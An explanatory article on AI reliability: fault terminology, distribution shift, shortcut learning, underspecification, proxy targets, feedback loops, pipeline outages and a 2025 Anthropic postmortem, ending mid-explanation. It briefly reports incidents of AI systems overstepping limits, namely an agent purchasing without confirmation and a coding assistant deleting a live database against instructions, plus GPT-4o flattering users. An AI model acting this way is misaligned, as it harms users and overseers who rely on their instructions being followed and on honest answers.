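# AI reliability and the ongoing review of data and algorithms

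## What reliability means for an AI system

The reliability of a system is the probability that it performs its intended function, under stated conditions, for a stated period. Engineers developed the idea for machines and later applied it to software. Unlike ordinary software, an artificial intelligence (AI) system gets part of its behaviour from data. A training program adjusts a model, which is a large set of numbers, until its outputs match recorded examples, and nobody writes down the rules the model follows. Its builders therefore cannot tell by inspecting it what it will do with a new case. They depend on review, meaning repeated checks of the data, the code and the results, before release and throughout the system's use.

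The definition has several parts, and leaving out any of them causes problems. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses an international standard's definition, which has the same parts: performance as required, a time interval and given conditions. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, shows in *Engineering a Safer World* why the conditions matter. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, nobody would say that the brakes failed, because they worked as designed and no brakes could have prevented the crash.

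In a hypothetical example, an insurer uses an AI system to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the system gets 1% of them wrong. It decides 99% of claims correctly, but it also makes 100 wrong decisions a month, so it never has a month without failures. Calling the system "99% reliable" therefore means little without specifying whether reliability is measured per claim or per month.

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it defines failure, specifies the operating conditions, and is backed by documented evidence. The insurer's 1% figure does not meet any of these requirements.

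Someone has to define failure before an AI system's failures can be counted. If an insurer uses the system to decide claims, a payment that is £2 short might or might not count as a wrong decision. The same is true of a correct refusal that cites a clause the policy does not contain. Pan and colleagues want the definition to cover unacceptable processes, such as unauthorised actions and breaches of privacy, as well as wrong outcomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects several incidents, including one in which OpenAI's Operator, a system that carries out tasks on websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure of reasoning if the steps that led to it were invalid. This seems right for an insurer that must give reasons to its customers, but it would be excessive for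 a spam filter.

Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and environment for which the claim holds. The insurer's 1% error rate might come from household claims on typed forms in an ordinary month. If all 100 wrong decisions fell among 400 flood claims, the system would be wrong on a quarter of those and right on everything else, and a wet autumn with more flood claims would push the overall error rate well above 1%. A company can make almost any system look reliable by drawing the conditions narrowly enough, so the conditions in the claim have to match the conditions of use.

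Evidence of reliability comes from tests before release and from monitoring and incident studies afterwards, and it goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow recorded and the affected parts retested, because results from the old configuration may no longer hold.

### Faults, errors and failures

Dependability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech uses the words interchangeably. Most follow the scheme that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a defect in data, code, model, settings or hardware.

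Suppose a programmer at the insurer writes code that reads dates with the day first. The fault is dormant and harmless until the insurer takes on a broker whose forms put the month first. One of these forms gives the date of an accident as 03/04, meaning 4 March, and the system stores 3 April. The fault is now active and has produced an error. Whether a failure follows depends on when cover began. If cover began in January, both dates fall within it and the decision is still right. If cover began on 20 March, the insurer pays for an accident that happened before the policy existed.

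Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the user, so a long run of good results does not show that a system is free of faults. They add that most faults left in large, complex software are elusive, because only rare combinations of internal state and outside requests activate them. The chain can also continue past the first failure, since a wrong result from one component is a new fault for the component that receives it. The mistaken payment goes into the insurer's records, and next year's model trains on it as a correct decision.

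This vocabulary fits trained models slightly less well than ordinary code, where an engineer can usually trace a failure to particular lines. A model's wrong answer may have no single defect behind it that anyone could identify and remove. The definition of a fault still applies, because Avižienis and colleagues describe it as the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, which leaves room for judgment. But finding and fixing a fault in a model is less straightforward than it sounds.

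### Capability, safety and security

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average, and it is what benchmarks usually measure. Suppose two insurance claims systems are each right 99% of the time. One always gets a particular kind of water-damage claim wrong, so the insurer can send those claims to its staff. The other makes errors at random, so the insurer can't know which claims to send. A central complaint of Rabanser and colleagues is that average scores don't show this difference. They describe reliability as independent of capability, meaning that a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be highly reliable within the limits set for it. This independence results partly from how they measure reliability. An agent that fails every task on every attempt gets a perfect score for consistency of outcome, but it has no chance of doing its job, so dependable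 work still requires some capability.

Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that is reliable, because it makes its product without interruption, but unsafe, because it releases toxic material into its surroundings.

A system is secure if no one accesses or handles it without authorisation. A reliable system can still be insecure. For example, an insurer's system could decide every claim correctly while a stranger reads the claimants' medical reports.

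### Passing a case to a person

Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and refers the case to a person instead of inventing a conclusion. This follows from the definition of reliability if the system's intended function is to decide claims within set limits and refer the rest.

Suppose the insurer's system handles 10,000 claims a month and usually decides 100 of them wrongly. If it refers 300 claims to staff, including 60 it would have got wrong, its wrong decisions drop to 40 out of 9,700, about 0.4%. Staff then have 300 more claims to decide, and they will get some of those wrong too. A system that referred all 10,000 claims would make no wrong decisions, but staff would have to decide every claim, so a sensible definition of failure also counts needless referrals.

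Referring a decision to a person works only if someone is free to answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a power cut blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, although they occasionally request a confirmation check first. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in a concentrated burst. Waymo acknowledged a backlog and delayed responses in a passage of its statement that Stanford CIS reproduces. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Each request was reasonable on its own, but the service stalled when so many cars asked at once.

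### The parts of a deployed system

People say "the model" when they mean the whole system, which hides most of the places where faults can occur. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) divides an AI system into data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, and notes that people make mistakes as developers, deployers and users. A finer division is more useful for finding faults. The entries below are for the invented insurer.

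| Part | In the claims system | A fault that could sit there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Past claims with the staff's decisions | Wrongly refused claims, recorded as correct refusals |
| Training code | The program that fits the model to those claims | A step that drops every claim without a photograph |
| Model | The numbers that turn a claim into a decision | A link between postcode and fraud that held only in old data |
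| Prompt and settings | Written instructions, and the confidence below which a claim goes to staff | A threshold of 0.09 where someone meant 0.90 |
| Retrieved documents | Policy wording that the system looks up for each claim | Last year's wording |
| Tools | The payment system and the customer database | A payment request that times out and then runs twice |
| Servers | The machines that run everything else | An overloaded machine that loses attachments |
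| Users | Claimants, and the staff who take referrals | A habit of approving whatever the screen suggests |

Prompts matter mainly for large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer questions, summarise documents and write code. Tools matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through a sequence of actions, usually with software tools. An agent's mistakes can therefore have effects beyond what appears on a screen. For example, Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

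Faults can also lie in how a system's components work together. Pan and colleagues describe an assistant for maintenance technicians that retrieves a procedure that a newer one has replaced. The language model presents the old procedure as current, and the technician follows it. No single component appears to have failed, but the design still has a fault in the sense used by Avižienis and colleagues because it omits a step to check whether a procedure is still in force.

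### Three kinds of unanticipated outcome

"Nobody could have foreseen it" is a common thing to hear after a failure, and it covers three quite different situations.

Sometimes an AI system fails in a known way that nobody tested for, and the obvious remedy is more thorough testing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and endorsed harmful ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it is a known tendency of language models. The DeepLearning.AI article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that testers were told to focus on tone and style, and that their instructions did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

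In other cases, each part works but the combination fails. The same update is an example, because it combined several changes. OpenAI said in its early assessment that each had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. Leveson gives an older example, the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers knew it would. The software treated these signals as a landing, as it was required to, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software both met their specifications. Even careful testing of each part separately would not have prevented this.

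A system can also fail because its specification never addressed the situation. Suppose an insurer's system is instructed to request missing signatures every seven days, and it keeps writing to ask for one after the policyholder has died with a claim open. Avižienis and colleagues call this a specification fault, and they observe that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences. They also concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A test compares behaviour with the specification, so it cannot find what the specification leaves out unless someone questions the specification itself.

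Researchers disagree about how far foresight can go. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and depend tightly on one another. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but find his conclusion too pessimistic. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship might sink. Their argument seems stronger for AI systems. The insurer cannot list every strange claim it will receive, but it can cap the amount the system may pay without a person's approval.

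### Who checks, and when

A level of review is a check by a distinct party or at a distinct point. Examples are an automated test, a colleague's review, an independent team's review and an outside audit. A grid can show which parties check the system at each stage of its life. The invented insurer's grid might look like this.

| | Data collection | Training | Release | Use | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
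| Automated test | Rejects impossible dates and amounts | Stops a run with abnormal results | Reruns 2,000 old claims on the new version | Counts referrals and reversed decisions daily | Reruns the failed claims on the repaired version |
| Colleague | Decides a sample of past claims afresh | Reads changes to the code | Reads a sample of decisions | Reads complaints | Writes up the causes |
| Independent team | Looks for missing kinds of claim | Nobody | Tests the system and can block it | Rechecks a random sample each quarter | Confirms that the repair works |
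| Outside auditor | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Visits once a year | Examines serious cases |

The boxes marked "nobody" matter because only an automated limit and one colleague can catch a fault that enters during training before the model is released. Even the checks in the filled boxes will miss the staff's past mistakes if they all treat the staff's past decisions as the right answers. Avižienis and colleagues class every modification of a system in use as development, so a model that the insurer retrains in June has to go through the earlier columns again.

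Checks at different levels can also disagree. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran formal evaluations, had internal experts try the model by hand, and tested it with a small group of users. In a passage quoted by the developer Willison (2025), OpenAI describes the expert sessions as "vibe checks", meant to catch what the other methods miss. According to the AI newsletter Interconnects, the expert testers sensed that something was wrong, but all the other scores looked strong, and OpenAI released the update.

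## Why a trained model fails on cases its tests did not show

Builders usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples picked at random and kept out of training. Suppose the insurer has 100,000 past claims, trains its model on 80,000 of them and tests it on the other 20,000. If the model gets 1% of the test claims wrong, its true error rate very probably lies between 0.86% and 1.14%. That estimate is precise, but it holds only for claims like those in the records, and new claims may differ. The test also counts a decision as correct whenever it matches the recorded one, though the records may contain something other than what the insurer wanted to know. Finally, two models with the same average error can differ in ways that matter later.

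### When the cases or the right answers change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Let x be a case, such as a claim with its form and photographs, and y the correct decision. P(x) describes how often each sort of case arrives, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the correct decision for a given x. In covariate shift, the simplest form, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. In concept drift, P(y|x) changes over time, so the same case now needs a different answer.

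Take the insurer whose model gets a quarter of flood claims wrong and everything else right. The overall error rate is the share of each kind of claim multiplied by the error rate on that kind, added up:

- ordinary month, 4% floods: 0.04 × 25% + 0.96 × 0% = 1%
- wet autumn, 12% floods: 0.12 × 25% + 0.88 × 0% = 3%

Wrong decisions have risen from 100 to 300 a month, although neither the model nor the right answer to any claim has changed. A held-out test on last year's claims would still show a 1% error rate, because the test contains last year's share of flood claims.

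Now suppose the insurer stops covering phones dropped at home, and it receives 500 such claims a month. The forms look the same as before, so P(x) is unchanged, but the correct decision has changed from "pay" to "refuse". The model keeps approving the claims, so its wrong decisions rise from 100 to 600 a month, while the old test still counts all the phone payments as correct. This kind of change is harder to detect than an unusual number of flood claims, because someone has to compare the decisions with up-to-date answers.

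O'Reilly's *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* describes a company that hired consultants to build a model to predict grocery demand. The model worked well at launch, but a year later it was overestimating demand for some items, which expired on the shelves, and underestimating demand for others, which sold out. Staff corrected the predictions by hand until they became too poor to use. Either kind of change can produce this pattern.

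Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, tested whether large language models, despite the amount of text they have been trained on, still do worse on requests that differ from their training examples. They used real requests that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned three fairly small models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), by training them further on examples of requests and answers. For some versions, they used examples from earlier months, other groups of users or other places. They compared each of these with a version fine-tuned on examples from the same setting as the test requests, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

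Across 192 such settings, the models with mismatched training lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was between groups of users. A mismatch in time alone did less damage. In one example, a model trained on the first few months lost 53% of comparisons on requests from month 7 and tied 15%. These figures measure performance relative to another model, not accuracy, and a model can lose most comparisons to a better-matched one and still give acceptable answers. The study therefore supports retraining a small specialised model on recent requests, but it gives no failure rate. It also provides little evidence about the largest general models, which it did not test.

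Tests also differ from use because benchmark questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, whereas a real user may ask "Is it covered?" without saying what "it" is. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five language models on factual questions with a key referent removed. The models should have asked for clarification, but did so only 33.7% of the time. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%, because the models now declined to answer some.

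Coding models have a similar weakness. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) compares complete programming tasks with versions that leave out part of the description. On average, answers to the incomplete versions were 2.79 times as inconsistent. On many individual tasks, however, a model repeated one interpretation, even over 25 attempts. A team that runs a model several times and looks for disagreement between its answers would get no warning on those tasks. The problem was smaller where the description included examples of inputs and outputs, so adding them may be an easy precaution for users.

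An agent's environment includes tools that other companies can change at any time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists such changes among the main forms of shift for agents, along with outdated stored memories. If the insurer's payment provider switches from pounds to pence, an agent that still sends amounts in pounds will pay £5 on a £500 claim. The agent would still pass a test against a saved copy of the old payment system.

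Rankings of agents don't carry over well between tasks either. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites Bandel and colleagues' analysis of six varied benchmarks, in which the rank correlation between benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the agents in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. At the lower end, an agent's lead on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will lead on another, and presumably no stronger evidence that it will do best on the insurer's own work.

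### Shortcut learning

A model learns whatever helps it match the recorded answers. If a cue happens to accompany the right answer in the training data, the model can rely on it without learning the task its builders intended. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named this shortcut learning and argued that many apparently separate problems of deep learning are symptoms of it. They noted that psychologists and teachers know of related problems in animals and students.

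In a well-known medical case, a model trained on photographs of skin lesions came to rely strongly on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The held-out photographs came from the same clinics and had the same marks, so relying on ink improved the test score. In use, the model is supposed to help diagnose lesions that doctors have not yet marked.

The insurer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose its staff sent an assessor only to claims they already suspected, then added the assessor's report to the file. A model trained on those files learns to refuse claims that have a report. It does well on held-out files, but new claims reach it before any assessor has visited, so it approves the suspicious ones.

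Removing information from a test can reveal whether shortcuts are available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) did this in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, using a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used set of such pairs, writers often used words like "nobody" and "never" in contradictions, so a model can guess many answers from the second sentence alone. The answers in a later set, ANLI, are harder to guess because its writers were trying to fool strong models.

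The researchers deleted every noun and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) ÷ (normal score − chance)

With three possible answers, random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. A model that normally scores 90% and drops to 61.7% without nouns keeps half of its advantage over chance (R = 50). Seven large language models that answer directly kept 36% to 70% of their advantage on MNLI, although people found many sentences without nouns difficult or impossible to label. On ANLI, the models kept only 14% to 29%.

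Memory could explain the difference, because MNLI is old and the models may have seen it in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. All eight models handled missing nouns better in new items that imitated MNLI than in those that avoided its cues. When the researchers deleted the small grammatical words that carry the cues, the advantage reversed. This is strong evidence that the models used shortcuts rather than memory, but weaker evidence about what they do with intact sentences, since a model that can guess from "never" when the nouns are missing might still use the nouns when they are there.

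Model size made little difference. The versions of OLMo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters kept 68% and 70% on MNLI. Only Grok 4.7, which reasons in writing before it answers, showed a possible improvement. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, so most of the gap disappeared. The researchers advise caution, since this result comes from one model tested on 400 items per task, without the correction for favouring a particular answer that they applied to most of the others. It remains unclear whether written reasoning generally reduces reliance on shortcuts.

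A model can also use sentence structure as a shortcut. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models associate grammatical patterns with subject areas, and that they perform worse when a familiar pattern appears in a different subject. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on the data in question. It did not test models that reason in writing.

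Shortcuts cause particular trouble for a system that refers doubtful cases to people. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading associations in training text produce confident, consistent errors, which larger models still make and common methods of detecting false statements miss. The insurer sends a claim to its staff only when the model's confidence falls below 0.90, so they do not review a wrong refusal made at 0.98.

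### Underspecification

In the skin example, a model had to use the wrong cue to get the best possible test score. Sometimes the data don't favour one cue over another. Suppose every claim for a burst pipe in the insurer's records came with a plumber's invoice. One model learns to look for a description of a burst pipe, another learns to look for the invoice, and they get identical test scores. Then the insurer introduces an online form that people fill in before the plumber arrives. These claims have no invoice, so only the first model keeps working.

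D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. When those models behave differently on new kinds of data, the process cannot select the one that works well. Which model it returns may depend on an arbitrary detail such as the random seed, a number that fixes the model's starting values and other chance elements of training.

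Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is how many days they stay infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day. Take two possibilities:

- β = 0.3 and D = 10, so growth is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- β = 0.7 and D = 2, so growth is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2

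Both fit the early figures equally well, so fitting those figures more skillfully can't show which is right. But the product βD, the number of people each case infects at the start, is 3 in the first epidemic and 1.4 in the second. With these values, the standard equations give a peak of about 30% of the population infected at once in the first epidemic and under 5% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They also prepared 30 copies of BiT, a larger model first trained on 300 million images. They tested the copies on distorted photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage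 points.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated photographs | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Photographs with altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on distorted ones, so a builder who picked the highest scorer would be picking almost at random. The larger model was far more accurate on every test, but a builder would still not know which copy to trust. Its copies varied less than the ResNet-50 copies on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast and on ObjectNet.

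The effect also appeared in models meant for practical use. Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina performed similarly on images from camera types used in training, but their performance varied more on images from a new type. In a language task, 100 copies of a system built on BERT, an older language model, had similar test scores. But the correlation between how strongly a copy associated jobs with women and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the copies. Chance can therefore affect which shortcut a model uses and how heavily it relies on it.

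There is some evidence that larger language models suffer less from this. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predictions of models trained with different seeds differ at each point in a text. The differences grew sharply partway through training. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. The models agreed more on common and grammatical words than on rare words and content words. That is encouraging for routine text, but less so for unusual insurance claims, which tend to depend on rare words. Two models that predict text similarly may also still handle a claim differently.

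### Predicting the wrong thing

A builder often cannot record what matters and instead uses a proxy, a measurable substitute. Suppose the insurer treats a past refusal as correct if the customer never appealed. Some customers rarely appeal, perhaps because they are ill or don't write easily, so their wrongful refusals are recorded as correct. The model learns to refuse people like them. The held-out claims use the same definition of a correct refusal, so the model's score rises as it learns this mistake.

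A US health-care algorithm made an error of this kind on a large scale. Hospitals used it to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of its type covered about 200 million people a year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, showed that it predicted patients' future medical costs instead of their need for care. Costs are easy to obtain from insurance records, and care for sick people costs more on average. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers attribute the gap to unequal access to care and the way the health system treats Black patients.

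The algorithm did not use race as an input, and anyone who checked its predictions against costs would have found little wrong. Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, for instance, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault because they compared the scores with a different outcome. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and target for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital, and linked these to diagnoses and laboratory results. At the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health, since people who see a doctor less often may have unrecorded illnesses. The laboratory results reduce this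 concern, because they also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

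Doctors made the final decision for many patients, but they corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing the sickest among them, 26.9%.

The researchers then trained new models in the same way on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at predicting costs, since the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. That seems a small loss for a programme meant to help sick people.

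The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, with the same inputs and training process, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped makers would carry out basic audits before such products reach patients. Those audits have to include a measure of the real goal, in this case health, or they will miss the same error.

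### Feedback

A model's decisions can determine which facts enter the records, and the next version of the model learns from those records. Suppose the insurer covers two towns, Northgate and Southgate, each with 1,000 claims a month. In both towns 5% of claims are fraudulent, so there are 50 frauds in each. The insurer can investigate 200 claims a month and records every claim that it doesn't investigate as honest. In the first month it happens to investigate more claims in Northgate. After each month it retrains its model, which then moves 40 investigations to the town with more recorded fraud. On average, this is what happens:

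| Month | Investigated in Northgate | Investigated in Southgate | Fraud found in Northgate | Fraud found in Southgate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 200 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

By the third month the records contain no fraud in Southgate. A model that approves every Southgate claim gets a perfect score on held-out claims from that month, even though it misses 50 frauds. The insurer's total doesn't reveal the problem either, because the insurer finds 10 frauds every month. If it chose 100 of its investigations at random, about 50 would be in each town, and over several months the results would show that the towns have similar rates of fraud.

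Agents can create such loops more directly because their actions, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes, change the environment they work in. An agent at the insurer might wrongly record in a customer's file that a claim is a duplicate. When the customer writes again, the agent reads the note, treats it as evidence and closes the second claim too. A test that starts each task with a clean file would never produce this failure.

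## Faults in the pipelines and servers around the model

A deployed model depends on other software to prepare its inputs, run its calculations and deliver its answers, and a fault in that software can make a good model give wrong answers. Suppose the insurer's training program calculates how long a customer had held a policy on the day of the accident, but the program that handles live claims calculates it up to the day the claim is processed. The model has learned, correctly, that claims for accidents in the first month of cover need closer checking. If a customer has an accident in week three and reports it in week seven, the model treats them as an established customer and approves the claim. A test on held-out claims would miss this fault, because the training program calculated the policy lengths for those claims too.

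Engineers call this training-serving skew. O'Reilly's *A Brief Guide to Running ML Systems in Production*, which draws on experience at Google, gives an extreme example in which the serving system mistakes a number representing a zip code for a cost. As one defence, it recommends a "golden set" of queries with expected answers worked out by hand. If the insurer regularly sent 50 such claims through the live system, including one from week three, it would have a good chance of noticing the wrong dates.

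### What breaks in a pipeline

A pipeline is the chain of programs that collects and prepares data, trains a model and puts the new version into use. "Technical debt" is the future work that a quick solution creates. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) argued that machine learning produces a lot of this debt, because a useful model is quick to build but the system around it commonly brings "massive ongoing maintenance costs".

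Sculley's list of risk factors includes data dependencies, configuration problems and undeclared consumers, which are other systems that use a model's output without its builders' knowledge. For example, the insurer's marketing department might start using the claims model's fraud score to decide who gets a renewal offer. If the claims team then changes the scale from 0–1 to 0–100, marketing will treat nearly every customer as a likely fraudster, and the claims team won't know there is a problem because it doesn't know marketing uses the score.

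Five years later, Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest pipelines, drawing on almost 15 years of experience. Most of the outages had more to do with the pipeline being a distributed system, meaning one that runs across many computers, than with machine learning. Chip Huyen's notes for a Stanford course, *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), report that 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes were scheduler errors and programs that joined data from several sources incorrectly.

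*Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) summarises the same study differently, with 30% of failures "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems". The two summaries don't quite match, since if 60 of the 96 failures were unrelated to machine learning, 37.5% were related to it. The study classified failures separately by whether they concerned machine learning and whether they concerned distributed computing, which may explain some of the difference. On either count, most of the failures needed ordinary software engineering rather than a better model.

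The study covers one pipeline at one company and includes only failures that somebody noticed. A crash is easy to notice, but a slight decline in a model's performance may go unreported for months, so the true share of machine-learning failures is probably higher than the study found. Huyen expects that share to grow as the surrounding tools mature.

The guide to running these systems describes fairly mundane failures. In one outage of a worldwide Google service, new models relied on software features that the older program serving them lacked. The same mismatch slowed the return to the previous version. In other cases, someone changed the format of the input data without updating the model. Nothing crashed, but the model's suggestions became less useful and users clicked on fewer of them.

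Faults in the systems around a model can easily be mistaken for distribution shift. According to Huyen, a large percentage of the apparent shifts on monitoring screens come from internal errors, such as missing values that a program has filled in wrongly, or the wrong version of a model. The usual response to a real shift is to retrain the model. But if a coding mistake makes the average claim appear to halve overnight, retraining on those figures would build the mistake into the next model.

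Changes to programs and configurations trigger most outages across Google's services as a whole. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* samples thousands of postmortems, which are written analyses of failures, from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, and new configurations triggered another 31%. Routine changes to settings therefore seem to deserve nearly as much review as new code.

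Hardware triggered only 2% of the outages, but a damaged chip can also return a wrong sum and keep working, which engineers call silent data corruption. One wrong sum among the billions behind an answer may or may not change that answer. A count of outages leaves out most of these errors, so the 2% figure doesn't show how often they happen.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some of their answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in unusual detail. The models named in the table are versions of Claude. A token is the unit in which a language model produces text, either a word or part of a word.

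| | Routing error | Output corruption | Compiler fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips | New code for choosing tokens exposed an older fault |
| Effect on text | Worse answers, often for several messages in a row | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | The most probable token sometimes dropped out |
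| Share of requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | No figure published | No figure published |
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| End | Fix began on 4 September and reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September | 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, 2 September for Sonnet 4 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Repair | Corrected routing rules | Return to the old setting, and a new test for unexpected characters | Return to the old code, then a more exact method of choosing tokens |

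The routing error began when Anthropic was preparing servers for a context window of one million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Some ordinary requests went to these servers and got worse answers, though Anthropic does not explain why. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads work across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The error peaked two days later.

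The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to have later messages go there too. Suppose 1,000 users each send 50 messages, and 0.8% of the 50,000 messages, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the 400 were scattered at random, about 330 users would get at least one bad answer, and most of those would get only one. If routing were perfectly sticky, 8 users would get only bad answers and the other 992 would get none.

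About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, and some were affected much more than others. The error rate also varied by where customers bought access. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, while the error affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI. A single reliability figure for Sonnet 4 would have been wrong for at least some of these customers.

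The output corruption affected the step where a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A change meant to speed up this calculation occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. This fault was the easiest to recognise, but it still took eight days to remove.

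The fault in the compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, has a longer history. The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens, and at zero the system should always take the most probable one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers occasionally lost that token when the temperature was zero. Engineers added a workaround.

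The cause was rounding. The models calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. In a simplified example, the best token has a probability of 0.4312, which one step records as the highest value. The next step keeps only tokens that reach that value, but it uses rounded numbers. The best token's probability is now 0.431, so the program discards it.

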